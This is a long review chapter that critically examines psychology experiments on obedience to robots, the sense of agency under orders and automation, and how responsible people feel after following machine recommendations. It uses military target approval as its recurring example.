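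Obedience to a human experimenter was nearly the same in the Polish and file-renaming experiments, at 90 and 86 per cent, but replacing the human with a robot made no difference in the first and a large difference in the second. The likeliest reason is that the file-renaming task depended more on the experimenter. Hardly anyone wants to rename files for 80 minutes, so participants needed pressure from whoever was in charge, and the robot exerted less of it. The Polish participants had only ten buttons to press, and the procedure stopped at the voltage where Milgram's learner first demanded to leave. Most people may go that far whoever is asking. In an earlier Polish replication with a human experimenter, covered in The Psychologist, 90 per cent also did.

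A procedure in which almost everyone obeys is a poor test of whether a robot has less authority than a professor. The groups were also small, with 18 of 20 participants finishing in each. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference therefore extends about 21 percentage points in either direction, so the experiment could have missed a sizeable difference.

The two tasks also differ in who appears to suffer when the participant obeys. Someone who keeps renaming files is bored, while someone who keeps pressing buttons believes he is hurting a stranger. The experiments differ in too many other ways to establish that people stand up to robots more readily for their own sake than for somebody else's.

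According to IEEE Spectrum, some participants thought Nao was malfunctioning when it made an unusual request, and some shifted the role of authority from the robot to a person. Believing that the robot was malfunctioning would lower obedience, while shifting authority to a person could preserve it, because the participant would still be obeying a human researcher, with the robot as a messenger.

### Robot advisers and civilian deaths

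Unlike the robots above, which made demands, the robot in *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) only gave advice, which makes this field study more relevant to decision-support systems. For three months, as part of a course, 62 US military cadets worked in a simulated command centre with an assistant that gathered intelligence, validated targets and analysed threats. The assistant was a humanoid robot for 41 randomly chosen cadets and a person for the other 21.

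At the end, the cadets faced a hypothetical war and chose among five ways of dividing the deaths between soldiers and civilians. Option 1 sacrificed all the soldiers and saved all the civilians, with about six million deaths. Option 5 did the reverse, with about four million deaths. Options 2 to 4 were compromises. Each cadet first chose without advice. The assistant then recommended minimising total deaths, which meant option 5, and the cadet chose again. Finally, it recommended minimising civilian deaths, which meant option 1, and the cadet chose a third time.

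| | Robot adviser | Human adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer after the first advice | 20 of 41 (49%) | 10 of 21 (48%) |
| Of those, changed again after the opposite advice | 18 of 20 | 10 of 10 |

Overall, the median answer rose from 2 to 3 after the first recommendation and returned to 2 after the second. Tossell and colleagues conclude that robots can influence moral judgments as effectively as humans, a stronger claim than their data support. The two percentages are almost identical, but with so few cadets the true difference could be about 25 percentage points in either direction. The researchers said they would test statistically whether the two advisers were equivalent, but reported no result.

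Every cadet also got the advice in writing. The robot did not look at them or speak while they decided, so they were comparing two texts they attributed to different advisers. The study had no group that chose three times without advice, so it could not measure how many cadets would have changed their minds anyway. Because the advice to protect civilians always came second, its apparent strength may partly reflect cadets returning to their original view.

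The researchers say nearly half of the 30 cadets who initially changed their answers made a lasting change, because 14 of them gave final answers that differed from their original ones. But only one cadet in the whole study ended up more willing to sacrifice civilians than at the start, so at least 13 of those 14 became more protective of civilians. The first recommendation, which was to sacrifice every civilian, therefore had almost no lasting effect.

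The cadets' written explanations fit poorly with the agentic state. At most 8 per cent of the cadets wrote anything like "just following orders". The cadets mostly gave their own reasons, such as the lower death toll or a soldier's duty to bear the risk. Several openly distrusted the robot, and one wrote that it "does not know moral correctness". These explanations deserve some caution, since Darley and Latané's students also denied an influence that was plain from their behaviour. The study did not measure how responsible the cadets felt, so its warning that advisers could displace responsibility goes beyond its data.

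The dilemma was also about values, and the cadets knew all the numbers. An analyst who sees 91 per cent beside the warehouse gets a factual judgment that she may be unable to check. One cadet called the robot "useful for intel, but I do not particularly trust it for advice". People with that attitude could reject a machine's moral advice but accept its account of what is in the building, and an error in that account would be enough to kill the patients.

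### From orders to recommendations

A target list doesn't order anyone to strike, and explicit orders mattered a good deal in Milgram's experiments. Haslam and colleagues pooled 21 of his versions and found that the strongest influence on obedience was whether the experimenter explicitly told teachers to increase the shocks. When teachers could choose the level, only 1 of 40 went to 450 volts. In another version, three teachers each proposed a level and the learner got the lowest. Two of the three were accomplices who always proposed going higher, so the participant could veto an increase by proposing less. Most participants used this veto, but 7 of 40 still went to 450 volts. This version is the closest Milgram came to testing a recommendation that a reviewer can veto.

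Participants who refused to continue had a strong reason to, because they could hear the learner screaming. In Milgram's pilot studies, where the learner made no protest, virtually everyone went to the last switch when told to. An analyst reviewing a recommended strike on a clinic hears no protest from the people there, so she could approve it without being deferential at all. In simulated drone tasks, people reversed 58 per cent of their target identifications when a robot disagreed at random. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) attributes this at least partly to the robot's apparent competence rather than its authority.

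Targeting software also doesn't usually prompt an analyst to reconsider a rejection. In the file-renaming and radar experiments, obedience meant carrying on after the robot had urged the participant to continue. An analyst who rejects one target on the list may simply be shown the next. Any pressure to accept would then have to come from elsewhere, perhaps from a daily quota or a superior who wants to know why she is so slow, and if she gave in to it she would be obeying a person rather than the software.

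The robot experiments have the same ambiguity, because human researchers set them up. *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* calls the experimenter the "true" authority, who had merely delegated some authority to the coach. Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?* describes a test in which 32 participants were more likely to trust a robot's help when it was assisting a human authority than when it was in charge. Armed forces also present decision-support systems as assistants. Analysts might therefore cooperate more with such a system than with a robot boss, while displacing their responsibility onto the commander who told them to use it.

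It is less clear why people obey the human authority. When Milgram moved his experiment from Yale to a dingy office in Bridgeport, 19 of 40 teachers still continued to the highest shock, and the pooled analysis found no reliable effect of the setting's prestige. When an apparent fellow participant took charge, 11 of 20 obeyed him. Clear direction may matter more than an impressive institution. If so, a commander's instruction to accept recommendations unless there is a reason not to could influence staff more than the software's reputation. Researchers could test this by giving staff the same recommendations with and without such an instruction, then asking them who made the decision.

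Open disagreement affected obedience much more than prestige did. Only 4 of 20 teachers went to the end when two experimenters gave conflicting instructions, and only 4 of 40 did so after two fellow teachers had refused to continue. If the analyst who saw people queuing outside the warehouse had voiced her doubts, the estimator and the lawyer might have found it easier to object too.

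## Loss of the sense of agency under orders and automated suggestions

People who hurt a stranger under orders have a good reason to say afterwards that the act did not feel like their own, whether or not that is true. This makes the excuses of the "teachers" in Milgram's obedience experiments hard to interpret. Psychologists have therefore looked for ways to measure the sense of agency without asking people about it. The best-known method measures how long an interval of less than a second seems to last.

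### Measuring agency in milliseconds

In a typical trial, a participant presses a key whenever she likes. A tone follows 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds later, in random order. In some experiments, another person gets an electric shock at the same moment. The participant then estimates the delay between the press and the tone, knowing only that it can be anything up to a second. She does this dozens of times.

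People tend to perceive the delay between a movement and its effect as shorter after a voluntary press than after an unintended movement, such as a twitch that researchers cause with a magnetic pulse to the brain. Psychologists call this intentional binding because the act and its effect seem closer together in time.

Suppose a participant completes three trials in which she chooses what to do and three in which someone gives her orders. Her answers might look like this, using invented numbers.

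| Actual delay | Estimate when choosing freely | Estimate under orders |
|---|---|---|
| 200 ms | 120 ms | 170 ms |
| 500 ms | 350 ms | 420 ms |
| 800 ms | 610 ms | 700 ms |
| Average: 500 ms | 360 ms | 430 ms |

Both averages are below the true 500 milliseconds, so researchers look at the difference between them. Her estimates are 70 milliseconds longer under orders, which is closer to the estimates people give for unintended movements. Researchers interpret this as a weaker sense of agency.

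Unintended movements produce longer estimates of the delay. Inferring the reverse, that longer estimates mean the act felt less intended, is valid only if nothing else about taking orders makes the delay seem longer.

Researchers can also ask people directly about their sense of agency. Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, asked people to rate from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused an aircraft's manoeuvre, which is close to a rating of control. Most of the other experiments asked how responsible people felt, which is a different question. The meaning of a rating is much clearer than that of a time estimate, but people are more likely to adjust a rating to look better.

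### Real shocks under orders

The neuroscientist Emilie Caspar has led most of the work on binding under orders. Caspar, Christensen and colleagues used real harm in *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain* (2016) to avoid Milgram's deception. Sixty female students, in pairs, took turns as "agent" and "victim". In one group, the agent could take five pence from her partner on each trial. In a smaller group, she could earn five pence by giving her partner a painful shock, and she could see her partner's hand twitch. For 60 trials she chose freely while the experimenter looked elsewhere. For another 60 the experimenter stood beside her and told her each time what to do.

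The average estimate was 370 milliseconds when agents chose and 437 under orders. The estimates under orders did not differ detectably from those in a control condition, in which the experimenter pushed the agent's finger down onto the key. A second experiment, with shocks only and 20 women in the analysis, gave similar averages of 366 and 424.5 milliseconds. The women also reported how responsible they had felt.

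| Condition | Felt responsibility |
|---|---|
| Chose freely whether to give a shock | 87% |
| Pressed a key with no shock at stake | 56% |
| Pressed under orders | 35% |
| Experimenter pushed her finger down | 18% |

The women felt about twice as responsible when they obeyed as when the experimenter moved their finger, but their time estimates were about the same in both cases. Caspar and colleagues write that people experience ordered acts in some ways as if they were passive. The time estimates support this better than the ratings do. The brain's electrical response to the tone was weaker under orders than after a free choice, which the researchers interpret as reduced processing of the outcome. But it was also weaker under orders than when the experimenter moved the woman's finger, so it can't simply reflect how voluntary the movement was.

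Orders lengthened the estimates even when the order was to leave the partner alone, so the effect seems to come from being told what to do. If it carries over to targeting, an analyst ordered to reject the warehouse should lose as much of her sense of agency as one ordered to approve it.

The first experiment had two avoidable weaknesses. Free choice always came before orders, so the estimates could have drifted during the session, and the experimenter stood over the agent in only one condition. Caspar's later experiments varied the order of the conditions and still found the effect. *Obedience induces agentic shifts* also found that obeying orders increases the perceived time between an act and its result.

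### Who feels agency in a chain of command

If people who take orders lose some of their sense of agency, the people who give the orders might gain it. Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018), in *Only giving orders?*, tested this with 36 women in groups of three, who took turns as commander, agent and victim. In one condition, the agent decided whether to give a shock while the commander watched. In the other, the commander decided and the agent obeyed. The commander and agent both estimated the delay between the agent's press and the tone that followed.

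| | When she decided | When the other woman decided |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 437 ms | 487 ms |
| Commander | 477 ms | 475 ms |

Agents' binding fell by about 50 milliseconds under orders, and commanders' binding did not rise when they gave them. The researchers call this result "socially pessimistic" because nobody seems to feel agency for the shock. The responsibility ratings look much less pessimistic, since commanders said they felt 81.5 per cent responsible, which was not reliably less than the 89 per cent reported by agents who chose freely. Agents under orders reported 41 per cent.

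Caspar and colleagues suspect that commanders reported what they knew they ought to feel. That may be part of it, but the time estimates are a poor test for commanders, who were judging the effect of somebody else's key press. In a second experiment, with 33 women, commanders gave orders by pressing a key of their own and estimated the time from that press to the tone. Their estimates again showed no gain, but the agent's response time now made the interval longer and more variable. The commanders' ratings, however, closely matched how much control they had. They felt 90 per cent responsible when the agent had to obey and 42 per cent when she could ignore their orders. For a commander who approves a list of targets, I expect the ratings to be the better guide.

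Most people in a review chain both receive decisions and pass them on. In *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues (2022) compared people who relayed the experimenter's orders to a human agent with people who chose the orders themselves and gave them either to a human or to a mechanical device that pressed the button. Binding did not differ between the three roles, but only 28 of the 48 participants gave usable estimates. Felt responsibility did differ, averaging 86 per cent for commanding the device, 76 per cent for commanding a human and 56 per cent for relaying.

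People may have felt more responsible with the device because they had no one else to share the act with, as diffusion of responsibility predicts. But the same team's brain-scanning study found almost no difference, with ratings of 82 and 81 per cent. The device also differed from a decision-support system in that it only carried out decisions and did not propose them.

Thirteen of the 48 participants deliberately disobeyed some of the orders they were supposed to relay as intermediaries, and ten of them did so to spare the victim.

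### Cadets, privates and officers

Soldiers routinely follow orders, so they might respond to them differently from students. Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of military training on the sense of agency*, first compared 38 new officer cadets at Belgium's Royal Military Academy with 39 civilian students, all men. Orders lengthened the civilians' estimates but made no detectable difference to the cadets'. The results did not depend on whether a uniformed captain or a civilian gave the orders. A second study compared 28 junior cadets, 27 privates and 30 senior cadets who had trained for about five years and become lieutenants. Of these groups, only the senior cadets gave longer estimates under orders, as the civilians had.

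Caspar and colleagues conclude that junior cadets and privates have a reduced sense of agency even when they choose freely, and that officer training, with its emphasis on accountability, may restore it. The scores they used can't establish this. To make people comparable, they subtracted each person's average from that person's estimates. A private who answered about 360 milliseconds whether he chose freely or followed orders would therefore score close to zero, and so would one who answered about 430 in both conditions, even though the first might have kept his full sense of agency under orders and the second might have had little to begin with.

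The studies also compared different people at one point in time, and the senior cadets had far more education than the privates. The researchers checked whether cadets with a stronger sense of agency were more likely to stay in the army, and found they were less likely to. They acknowledge that only a study following the same soldiers over time could show what training does. The later *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience* found that officer cadets had a weaker sense of agency than civilians when they disobeyed orders, even to help someone, perhaps because their job is to follow orders.

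### When a machine does part of the work

Berberian and colleagues tested automation with a simulated aircraft. Thirteen people from a French aerospace laboratory, none of them expert at controlling an aircraft, watched the simulated one fly along a route until another aircraft got in the way. The system always detected the conflict, but the amount of remaining work left to the person varied.

| Level of automation | What the person did |
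|---|---|
| Lowest | Chose a new heading, set it and engaged it |
| Second | Set and engaged a heading the system had chosen |
| Third | Pressed a button to engage a heading the system had chosen and set |
| Full | Watched |

A message then reported whether the manoeuvre had worked, and the person estimated how long the message had taken to appear. With each step up in automation, people estimated longer delays and gave lower ratings of how much they had caused the manoeuvre. The third level is the most relevant to strikes, because the person only approved what the system had prepared. People at this level made the same final key press as those at the lower levels, but the key press seemed less closely tied to its effect.

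The experiment was small, with only nine trials per person at each level, and automation made no significant difference at the shortest delay, 750 milliseconds. At full automation there was no key press, so people timed the message from a green light. Berberian and colleagues report that each person's estimates and ratings were strongly correlated (−0.84 on average). But there were only four levels of automation, and any two things that change steadily with automation would correlate across them, so the correlation doesn't show that the estimates and ratings measure the same experience.

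In *Fire! Do Not Fire!*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2023) studied the question in a setting closer to targeting. Thirty-one Belgian cadets played drone operators who decided whether to attack an enemy on a radar grid. Five allies would die if they held fire, while attacking carried a 10 to 50 per cent chance of killing 10, 20 or 30 allies near the enemy. The cadets worked with basic visual help, then with an added risk scale or with a system that recommended whether to attack.

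The system recommended whichever choice had the lower expected losses. With 20 allies at a 20 per cent risk, an attack would cause four deaths on average, so it recommended attacking. At a 40 per cent risk the figure was eight, so it recommended holding fire.

Binding did not change with the level of help, but felt responsibility did. On a scale from −100 to 100, responsibility averaged 84 with basic help, 72 with the risk scale and 59 with recommendations, though the last two did not differ significantly. The cadets felt less responsible even though they always made the final decision. This fits the idea of a moral buffer better than Berberian's result does, because Berberian's participants had less to do.

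The rate of attack did not change significantly either, but this is weak evidence that the cadets ignored the system. Its rule favoured attacking in seven of the 15 difficult combinations, holding fire in seven and neither in one, so a cadet who followed it perfectly would still have attacked about half the time. The cadets did choose the option with the lower expected losses slightly more often with recommendations (96 per cent) than with the risk scale (93 per cent).

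In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), Salatino, Prével, Caspar and Lo Bue compared an aggressive AI, a conservative AI and no AI in a similar task. The AI influenced cadets' decisions in the morally difficult trials, and cadets felt less responsible with either AI. Binding was stronger in the difficult trials than in the easy ones, whereas in the 2023 experiment it had been weaker.

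The two experiments therefore produced consistent results for felt responsibility but contradictory results for binding. Summaries can easily lose this distinction between measures. *Exploring human-autonomous interactions* (Lo Bue, Prével and Salatino, 2026) cites both drone experiments alongside Berberian's as evidence of "responsibility shift", although Berberian's participants rated whether they had caused the manoeuvre, not whether they were responsible for it.

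Machine assistance does not always change what people do. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision Making in Military Contexts* reports that image-recognition software made no significant difference to whether people chose to shoot in simulated battlefield scenarios from the University of New South Wales. The scenarios were simple, and people felt confident in what they could see for themselves. An analyst who cannot see inside a warehouse is in a much weaker position to disagree with a machine's recommendation to strike it.

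### What else binding might measure

The main objection to all these time estimates is that they may reflect perceived causality rather than agency. The psychologist Marc Buehner argues that people perceive causes and their effects as closer together in time, and that intention at most strengthens this effect. An order could then lengthen the estimate because the order seems to be the real cause of the shock and the key press only an intermediate step. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* interprets Berberian's result partly in this way, as a weaker perception of the causal link between an act and its effect.

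The best answer to this objection comes from the second of the 2018 experiments, in which an instruction appeared on the agent's screen in every condition, but in one she was free to ignore it. Her estimates averaged 372 milliseconds when she could ignore it and 413 when she had to obey, so the mere presence of an earlier event can't explain the difference.

A critic could answer that only an instruction a person must obey settles what will happen. This is true, but it makes causality hard to separate from agency. A person whose key press settles nothing has less control, and it would be odd if she felt otherwise. On this reading, binding tracks how much control people actually have. That would weaken it as evidence of a moral buffer, which is supposed to make people feel less involved than they are.

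Predictability is another possible explanation, since people may bind an effect more strongly to their act when they expect it. In Caspar's experiments, however, the same tone followed every press, with the same range of delays, whether or not the agent was under orders. In one condition of the 2018 experiment, the commander's key produced a random instruction. Agents' estimates barely changed, at 411 milliseconds, but this is weak evidence about predictability, because agents could read the instruction before they pressed, whether or not it was random.

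Orders also leave people with fewer options. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* describes an experiment in which people had a stronger sense of agency when they had more options. Caspar and colleagues reply in the 2020 paper that every military group had the same options, yet orders affected only some of them. The number of options therefore can't fully explain the effect, though it could still account for much of it in civilians.

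The measure also gives inconsistent results. Caspar and colleagues found in 2016 that agents' estimates were shorter when they took their partner's money than when they left it. In the second 2018 experiment, agents' estimates were longer when they gave a shock than when they did not. This inconsistency and the conflicting drone results make it risky to draw conclusions from binding when the ratings support different ones.

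### From milliseconds to conduct

A difference of 50 or 60 milliseconds in binding does not show how anyone will behave, even if binding measures agency perfectly. In the first 2018 experiment, women gave slightly more shocks as commanders than as agents (31.6 against 29.2 out of 60). In the second, they gave fewer as commanders (31.3 against 36.3), although commanders showed no gain in binding in either experiment. How much binding a woman lost as a commander also did not predict how many more shocks she gave in that role.

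Caspar and colleagues suggest that the reversal occurred because the victim in the second experiment could not tell whether the agent or the commander had chosen the shock, so agents could hide behind the commander's instruction. They offered this explanation after the fact, and it needs its own test. If it is right, conduct may depend more on whether outsiders can trace a decision than on how the key press feels.

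The experiments also do not show that a strong sense of agency helps people refuse orders, because too few of the soldiers in the 2020 studies disobeyed for the researchers to test this. Caspar and colleagues wrote in 2016 that their finding of a weaker sense of agency under orders does not legitimise the defence of "only obeying orders", because society can still expect people to resist.

Time estimates also stop reflecting changes in the sense of agency when the effect comes more than about four seconds after the act. A bomb released from high altitude takes longer than that to land, and the analyst who nominated the warehouse may have signed off days earlier. Researchers would have to ask her about her sense of agency over the strike, because this method can't measure it.

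In Caspar's work, the closest thing to a recommendation is an instruction that agents were free to ignore. They disregarded it about a third of the time and felt 83 per cent responsible for what they did. Salatino's cadets were equally free to ignore the software, but felt less responsible when they received its advice. One of many differences between the experiments is that the commander's instruction was only another student's preference, while the software's advice seemed to be based on information about which choice would save more lives.

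## How responsible people feel after following a machine's advice

Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, found that software that took options away had no detectable effect on how responsible people felt until it left them only one option. One might have expected such software to reduce felt responsibility more than the advice in Salatino's study, which the cadets were free to ignore.

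They recruited 280 people online and analysed the answers of 274. Each person watched ten 40-second videos from a self-flying delivery drone. Thirty seconds into each video the drone got into trouble, for example because of bad weather, and a sound signalled that the person was now in charge. Ten seconds later the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. The person had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

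One group could choose any of the six actions. For the other groups, a simulated AI greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe and left four, two or one available. The right action was among those available until the tenth round, when all six actions led to a crash so that every participant would experience at least one crash. Participants then rated their agreement with the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" from 1 to 7.

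People with one option felt less responsible than people with two, four or six, with no detectable difference among those three groups. The one-option group also saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. It is unclear whether they held the AI more responsible. Faas and colleagues write in their abstract that judgements of the AI did not change, but their results include a significant difference between the one-option and six-option groups.

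Nobody could have saved the drone in the tenth round, so the one-option group had good reason to feel less responsible. The other groups felt responsible for the crash even though none of their options would have prevented it, seemingly because they had been given a choice.

Participants' earlier mistakes could also explain their responsibility ratings. In the first nine rounds, the one-option group made better decisions than the other three groups, which did about equally well. Someone who had already crashed several drones might take more of the blame for "the crash".

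### Safety against responsibility

Faas and colleagues describe a trade-off between preventing accidents and keeping the overseer responsible. Cutting the overseer's options from six to two did not detectably improve accuracy or reduce felt responsibility, but cutting them to one did both. A designer who wanted the safety gain would therefore have to leave the overseer with almost nothing to decide. The researchers ask whether the law should require human oversight at all in such cases.

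They also warn designers against adding pseudo-choices, options that only make it look as if the user is deciding. The tenth round suggests that such options might work, since someone with two equally useless buttons could feel about as responsible as someone with a real decision.

An analyst who can only approve or reject the warehouse as a target seems to be in the same position as the one-option group. But rejecting every action did nothing to help the drone, and participants did it in fewer than 2 per cent of 2,800 decisions, whereas rejecting the warehouse would save the clinic. The analyst should therefore still feel responsible as long as rejection seems like a real option, which it may not if she has a quota to meet.

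### Sharing a selfish choice with a computer

A machine can also share a decision as an equal partner, without advising anyone or restricting their options. Kirchkamp and Strobel tested this in *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine* (2018), in which 399 people played a version of the dictator game, where one player divides money with another who has no say. The decider could take €12 and leave the recipient €2, or give each of them €10.

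Some people decided alone whether to choose a selfish split. Others decided with a second person who stood to receive the same amount as they did, and the selfish split went ahead only if both chose it. In a third group, a computer cast the second person's vote. It chose the selfish split about as often as people had in earlier sessions, and the deciders knew this. Before learning the outcome, the deciders rated their responsibility and guilt from 0 to 100.

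| Difference in average rating (95% confidence interval) | Alone, compared with sharing with a person | Sharing with a computer, compared with a person |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility for the outcome | 14.1 higher (7.6 to 20.5) | 2.4 lower (−8.9 to 4.2) |
| Guilt if the selfish split went ahead | 5.0 higher (−6.1 to 16.1) | 0.9 higher (−10.4 to 12.2) |

Kirchkamp and Strobel expected people to feel more responsible when deciding with a computer than with another person, reasoning that a computer cannot bear responsibility. They found no such difference in how responsible people felt for the outcome. People paired with a computer rated their responsibility about 16 points lower than people who decided alone, based on combining the two differences in the table.

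The published summaries are confusing. Strobel and Kirchkamp (2017) reported a "strong treatment effect on perceived responsibility" in a conference paper, but Kirchkamp and Strobel (2019) reported no treatment effect in the journal version of the same name. The null result concerns the type of partner, so it doesn't mean that sharing a decision leaves felt responsibility unchanged.

This is some of the best evidence for Cummings's suggestion that people offload responsibility onto computers as they do onto colleagues. The computer gave no advice and had no expertise, so people had little reason to defer to it as an authority, which makes diffusion a better explanation than displacement. However, deciders with a partner could not impose the selfish split by themselves, so some of the fall in their ratings may accurately reflect their reduced control.

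Feeling less responsible was also not clearly linked to guilt or behavior. Selfish choices were least common among people who decided alone and most common among those with a human partner, but the differences were not significant.

### When people give the machine its instructions

Commanders may also decide what a system should look for. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied a civilian version of this role in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. Participants saw ten die rolls and earned 1 to 6 cents for each, depending on the number reported. Some reported the numbers themselves, and others instructed a machine to report them.

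| How participants reported | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The first experiment had 597 participants, and a second with 801 gave similar results. Köbis and colleagues think vague instructions make cheating easier because people can profit without spelling out a lie. Similarly, an officer who would never order a strike on a doubtful building might ask for a longer target list.

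The 15 per cent figure probably exaggerates the effect. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so people choosing at random would have been counted as honest about 14 per cent of the time. But the main findings held when the researchers compared the numbers reported, so the way they counted honesty does not fully explain the effect.

It is less clear that people cheated because they felt less responsible. Köbis and colleagues asked about moral emotions at the end of each study and found no clear pattern. When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, they asked machines to cheat at the die-roll task about as often as they asked people. Cheating seems to have depended more on how explicit the instructions had to be than on whether a machine received them.

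### Measuring the operator's share

A rating shows how responsible someone feels, but not how much they contributed. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, proposed a measure of the contribution:

Resp(Z) = H(Z/Y) / H(Z)

Z is the action taken, such as striking or not striking, and Y is the machine's output. The slash means "given", which most textbooks write as a vertical bar. H is entropy, which quantifies uncertainty and is calculated as −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possible result. Entropy is one bit when two results are equally likely and zero when the result is certain. The measure is the share of uncertainty about the action that remains once the machine's output is known. It is 0 if the action can be predicted with certainty from the output and 1 if knowing the output doesn't reduce the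 uncertainty.

Suppose a system recommends striking half the sites it examines and sparing the other half. An operator who always agrees scores 0, because the recommendation completely predicts what he does. Another operator departs at random from 5 per cent of recommendations. He still strikes half the sites, so H(Z) is one bit. Someone who knows the recommendation can be 95 per cent sure of his action, which leaves

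H(Z/Y) = −(0.95 log₂ 0.95 + 0.05 log₂ 0.05) ≈ 0.07 + 0.22 = 0.29 bits

He scores 0.29. The score depends only on how often operators depart from the machine's output, and not on why.

| Operator | Score |
|---|---|
| Accepts every recommendation without looking | 0 |
| Checks every site carefully and agrees each time | 0 |
| Overrules 5% of recommendations at random | 0.29 |
| Overrules 5%, spread evenly over both kinds, because they are wrong | 0.29 |
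| Ignores the machine and tosses a coin | 1 |

This is a serious flaw in a measure of human control. An armed force that used the measure as a target could improve its score by having operators overrule the machine arbitrarily. If the machine made no errors, a careful operator would get no credit for checks that might have caught one.

Douer and Meyer claim to measure only causal contribution, which they distinguish from legal and moral responsibility. Their calculations for weapons also assume an operator who makes the best possible use of all the available information, and who therefore would not overrule anything at random. The problem arises when researchers apply the measure to real people.

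The ideal operator's share depends heavily on sensitivity, which is how well the operator and the machine each tell targets from everything else. The share falls below 20 per cent once the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, but it can rise again if the operator and the designers disagree about which errors are worse. With a machine three times as sensitive, a large disagreement raises the share from under 10 per cent to between 40 and 50 per cent. A reviewer who cares much more about sparing civilians than the designers did would therefore have a larger part in the decision, even if the machine were better at recognising targets.

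The model gives the same score to an operator who must approve each attack and to one who can only veto it, because both get the same information. But it doesn't include time, so an operator with ten seconds to veto an attack, as Cummings describes for the Patriot, would get the same score as one who had time to consider whether to approve it.

*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) partly addressed the problem of random departures by adding measures for a single past event. One of them measures how reasonable the chosen action was, given what the person knew. It equals e^(V − B), where V is the chosen action's expected value and B is the best action's, so the best action scores 1. If approving a strike has an expected value three units lower than rejecting it, approval scores e⁻³, or about 0.05.

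An arbitrary decision to overrule good advice would now score badly. But the result depends on how someone converts deaths and military advantage into units, and doubling every value would cut the 0.05 to about 0.002. The measure is also based only on what the person knew, so an analyst who never opened the daytime image of people queuing at the warehouse could get a perfect score.

### How people's own ratings compare

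Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, compared their original measure of responsibility with people's own ratings. Sixty students played factory inspectors and sorted rectangles by length into intact and defective items, helped by a classifier's red or green signal. Intact and defective rectangles overlapped in length, and the experimenters varied the overlap to make some students better at the task than others. Every student used both a weak and a strong classifier.

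| Student and classifier | Score with ideal use of the classifier | Actual score | Student's own rating (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak student, weak classifier | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Weak student, strong classifier | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Strong student, weak classifier | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Strong student, strong classifier | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The students' average ratings closely followed their average actual scores, with a correlation of 0.94 across these four combinations and two from a second experiment. Because the correlation comes from only six group averages, it shows little about how well any one person judges their own share.

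Students rated how much they had used the classifier and whether they could have done as well without it, but not how guilty or responsible they felt for a wrong answer.

The weak students with the strong classifier show the measure's flaw. They scored 46 per cent, almost four times the ideal, because they overestimated their own judgement. They would have made better decisions by simply following the classifier.

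The students' ratings depended more on how good the classifier seemed than on how much they had actually contributed. In the second experiment, 30 weak students used two equally sensitive classifiers, but one flagged so many items that only about half its flags were right. The students rated their own contribution at 4.2 with that classifier and 2.3 with the other. Seeing a machine make mistakes may therefore help people feel that the decision is theirs. However, the students learned after every trial whether they had been right, while a strike cell may never learn what was in a building it destroyed.

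In *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019) applied the responsibility measure at an Israeli cheese factory. When a sensor indicated that a milk tank was empty, the control-room operator started a cleaning cycle. The sensor's alerts were right 99.975 per cent of the time and checking a tank took a 15-minute trip, so always complying was the most efficient policy. An operator who followed it scored 0 on the measure.

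The researchers then described a hypothetical operator who complied with a false alert and ruined about 2,000 litres of milk. The factory's own operator rated this person's responsibility as low, explaining that following such a reliable alert was customary and logical, although managers and co-workers disagreed. This was one person's judgment of an imagined colleague, so it only illustrates how compliance can seem blameless to someone in the operator's position.

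The shift supervisor pointed out that the operator could have called him. In the scenario, he had filled that tank half an hour earlier. The model left this option out, so a score of 0 doesn't show that the operator had no useful option. The case for complying also depends on the error rate. About one alert in 4,000 was false, whereas about one nomination in eleven would be wrong at the warehouse's score of 91 per cent, even if that score is well calibrated.

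### When the feeling falls and whether it affects checking

Salatino's cadets felt less responsible even though they still had both options, whereas people in Faas and colleagues' delivery-drone experiment felt about as responsible after losing four of their six. The most likely reason is that the cadets' software named the better option, so they didn't have to compare the two themselves. The drone software only ruled out bad options, which left people to compare the remaining two. Neither team compared the two kinds of help directly. Faas and colleagues also chose their sample size to detect medium effects, so they could have missed a small drop in responsibility between six options and two.

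Ratings of human responsibility also fall when people read about a human with less say in a decision. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, the average rating for a legal decision dropped from 5.56 to 3.87 out of 7 as the AI's role grew. This result was close to guaranteed, because the scenarios described how much authority the human had.

Feeling responsible matters most in strike decisions if it makes people check the machine's advice. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) tested whether it does with 93 people, mostly psychology students, who used an AI dashboard to choose five of ten job applicants. The dashboard misjudged three applicants in each of two tasks, and users could discover the errors only by opening more detailed pages. One group got basic instructions. A second also got a warning that such systems make errors. A third learned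 that they were legally responsible for the decision and would have to explain it afterwards.

People who looked at more of the detailed pages chose better applicants. The warning about errors led people to check more. The reminder of responsibility did not, although it did make people feel more responsible. The group that received it rated their feeling of responsibility at 3.50 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.64 for the group with basic instructions.

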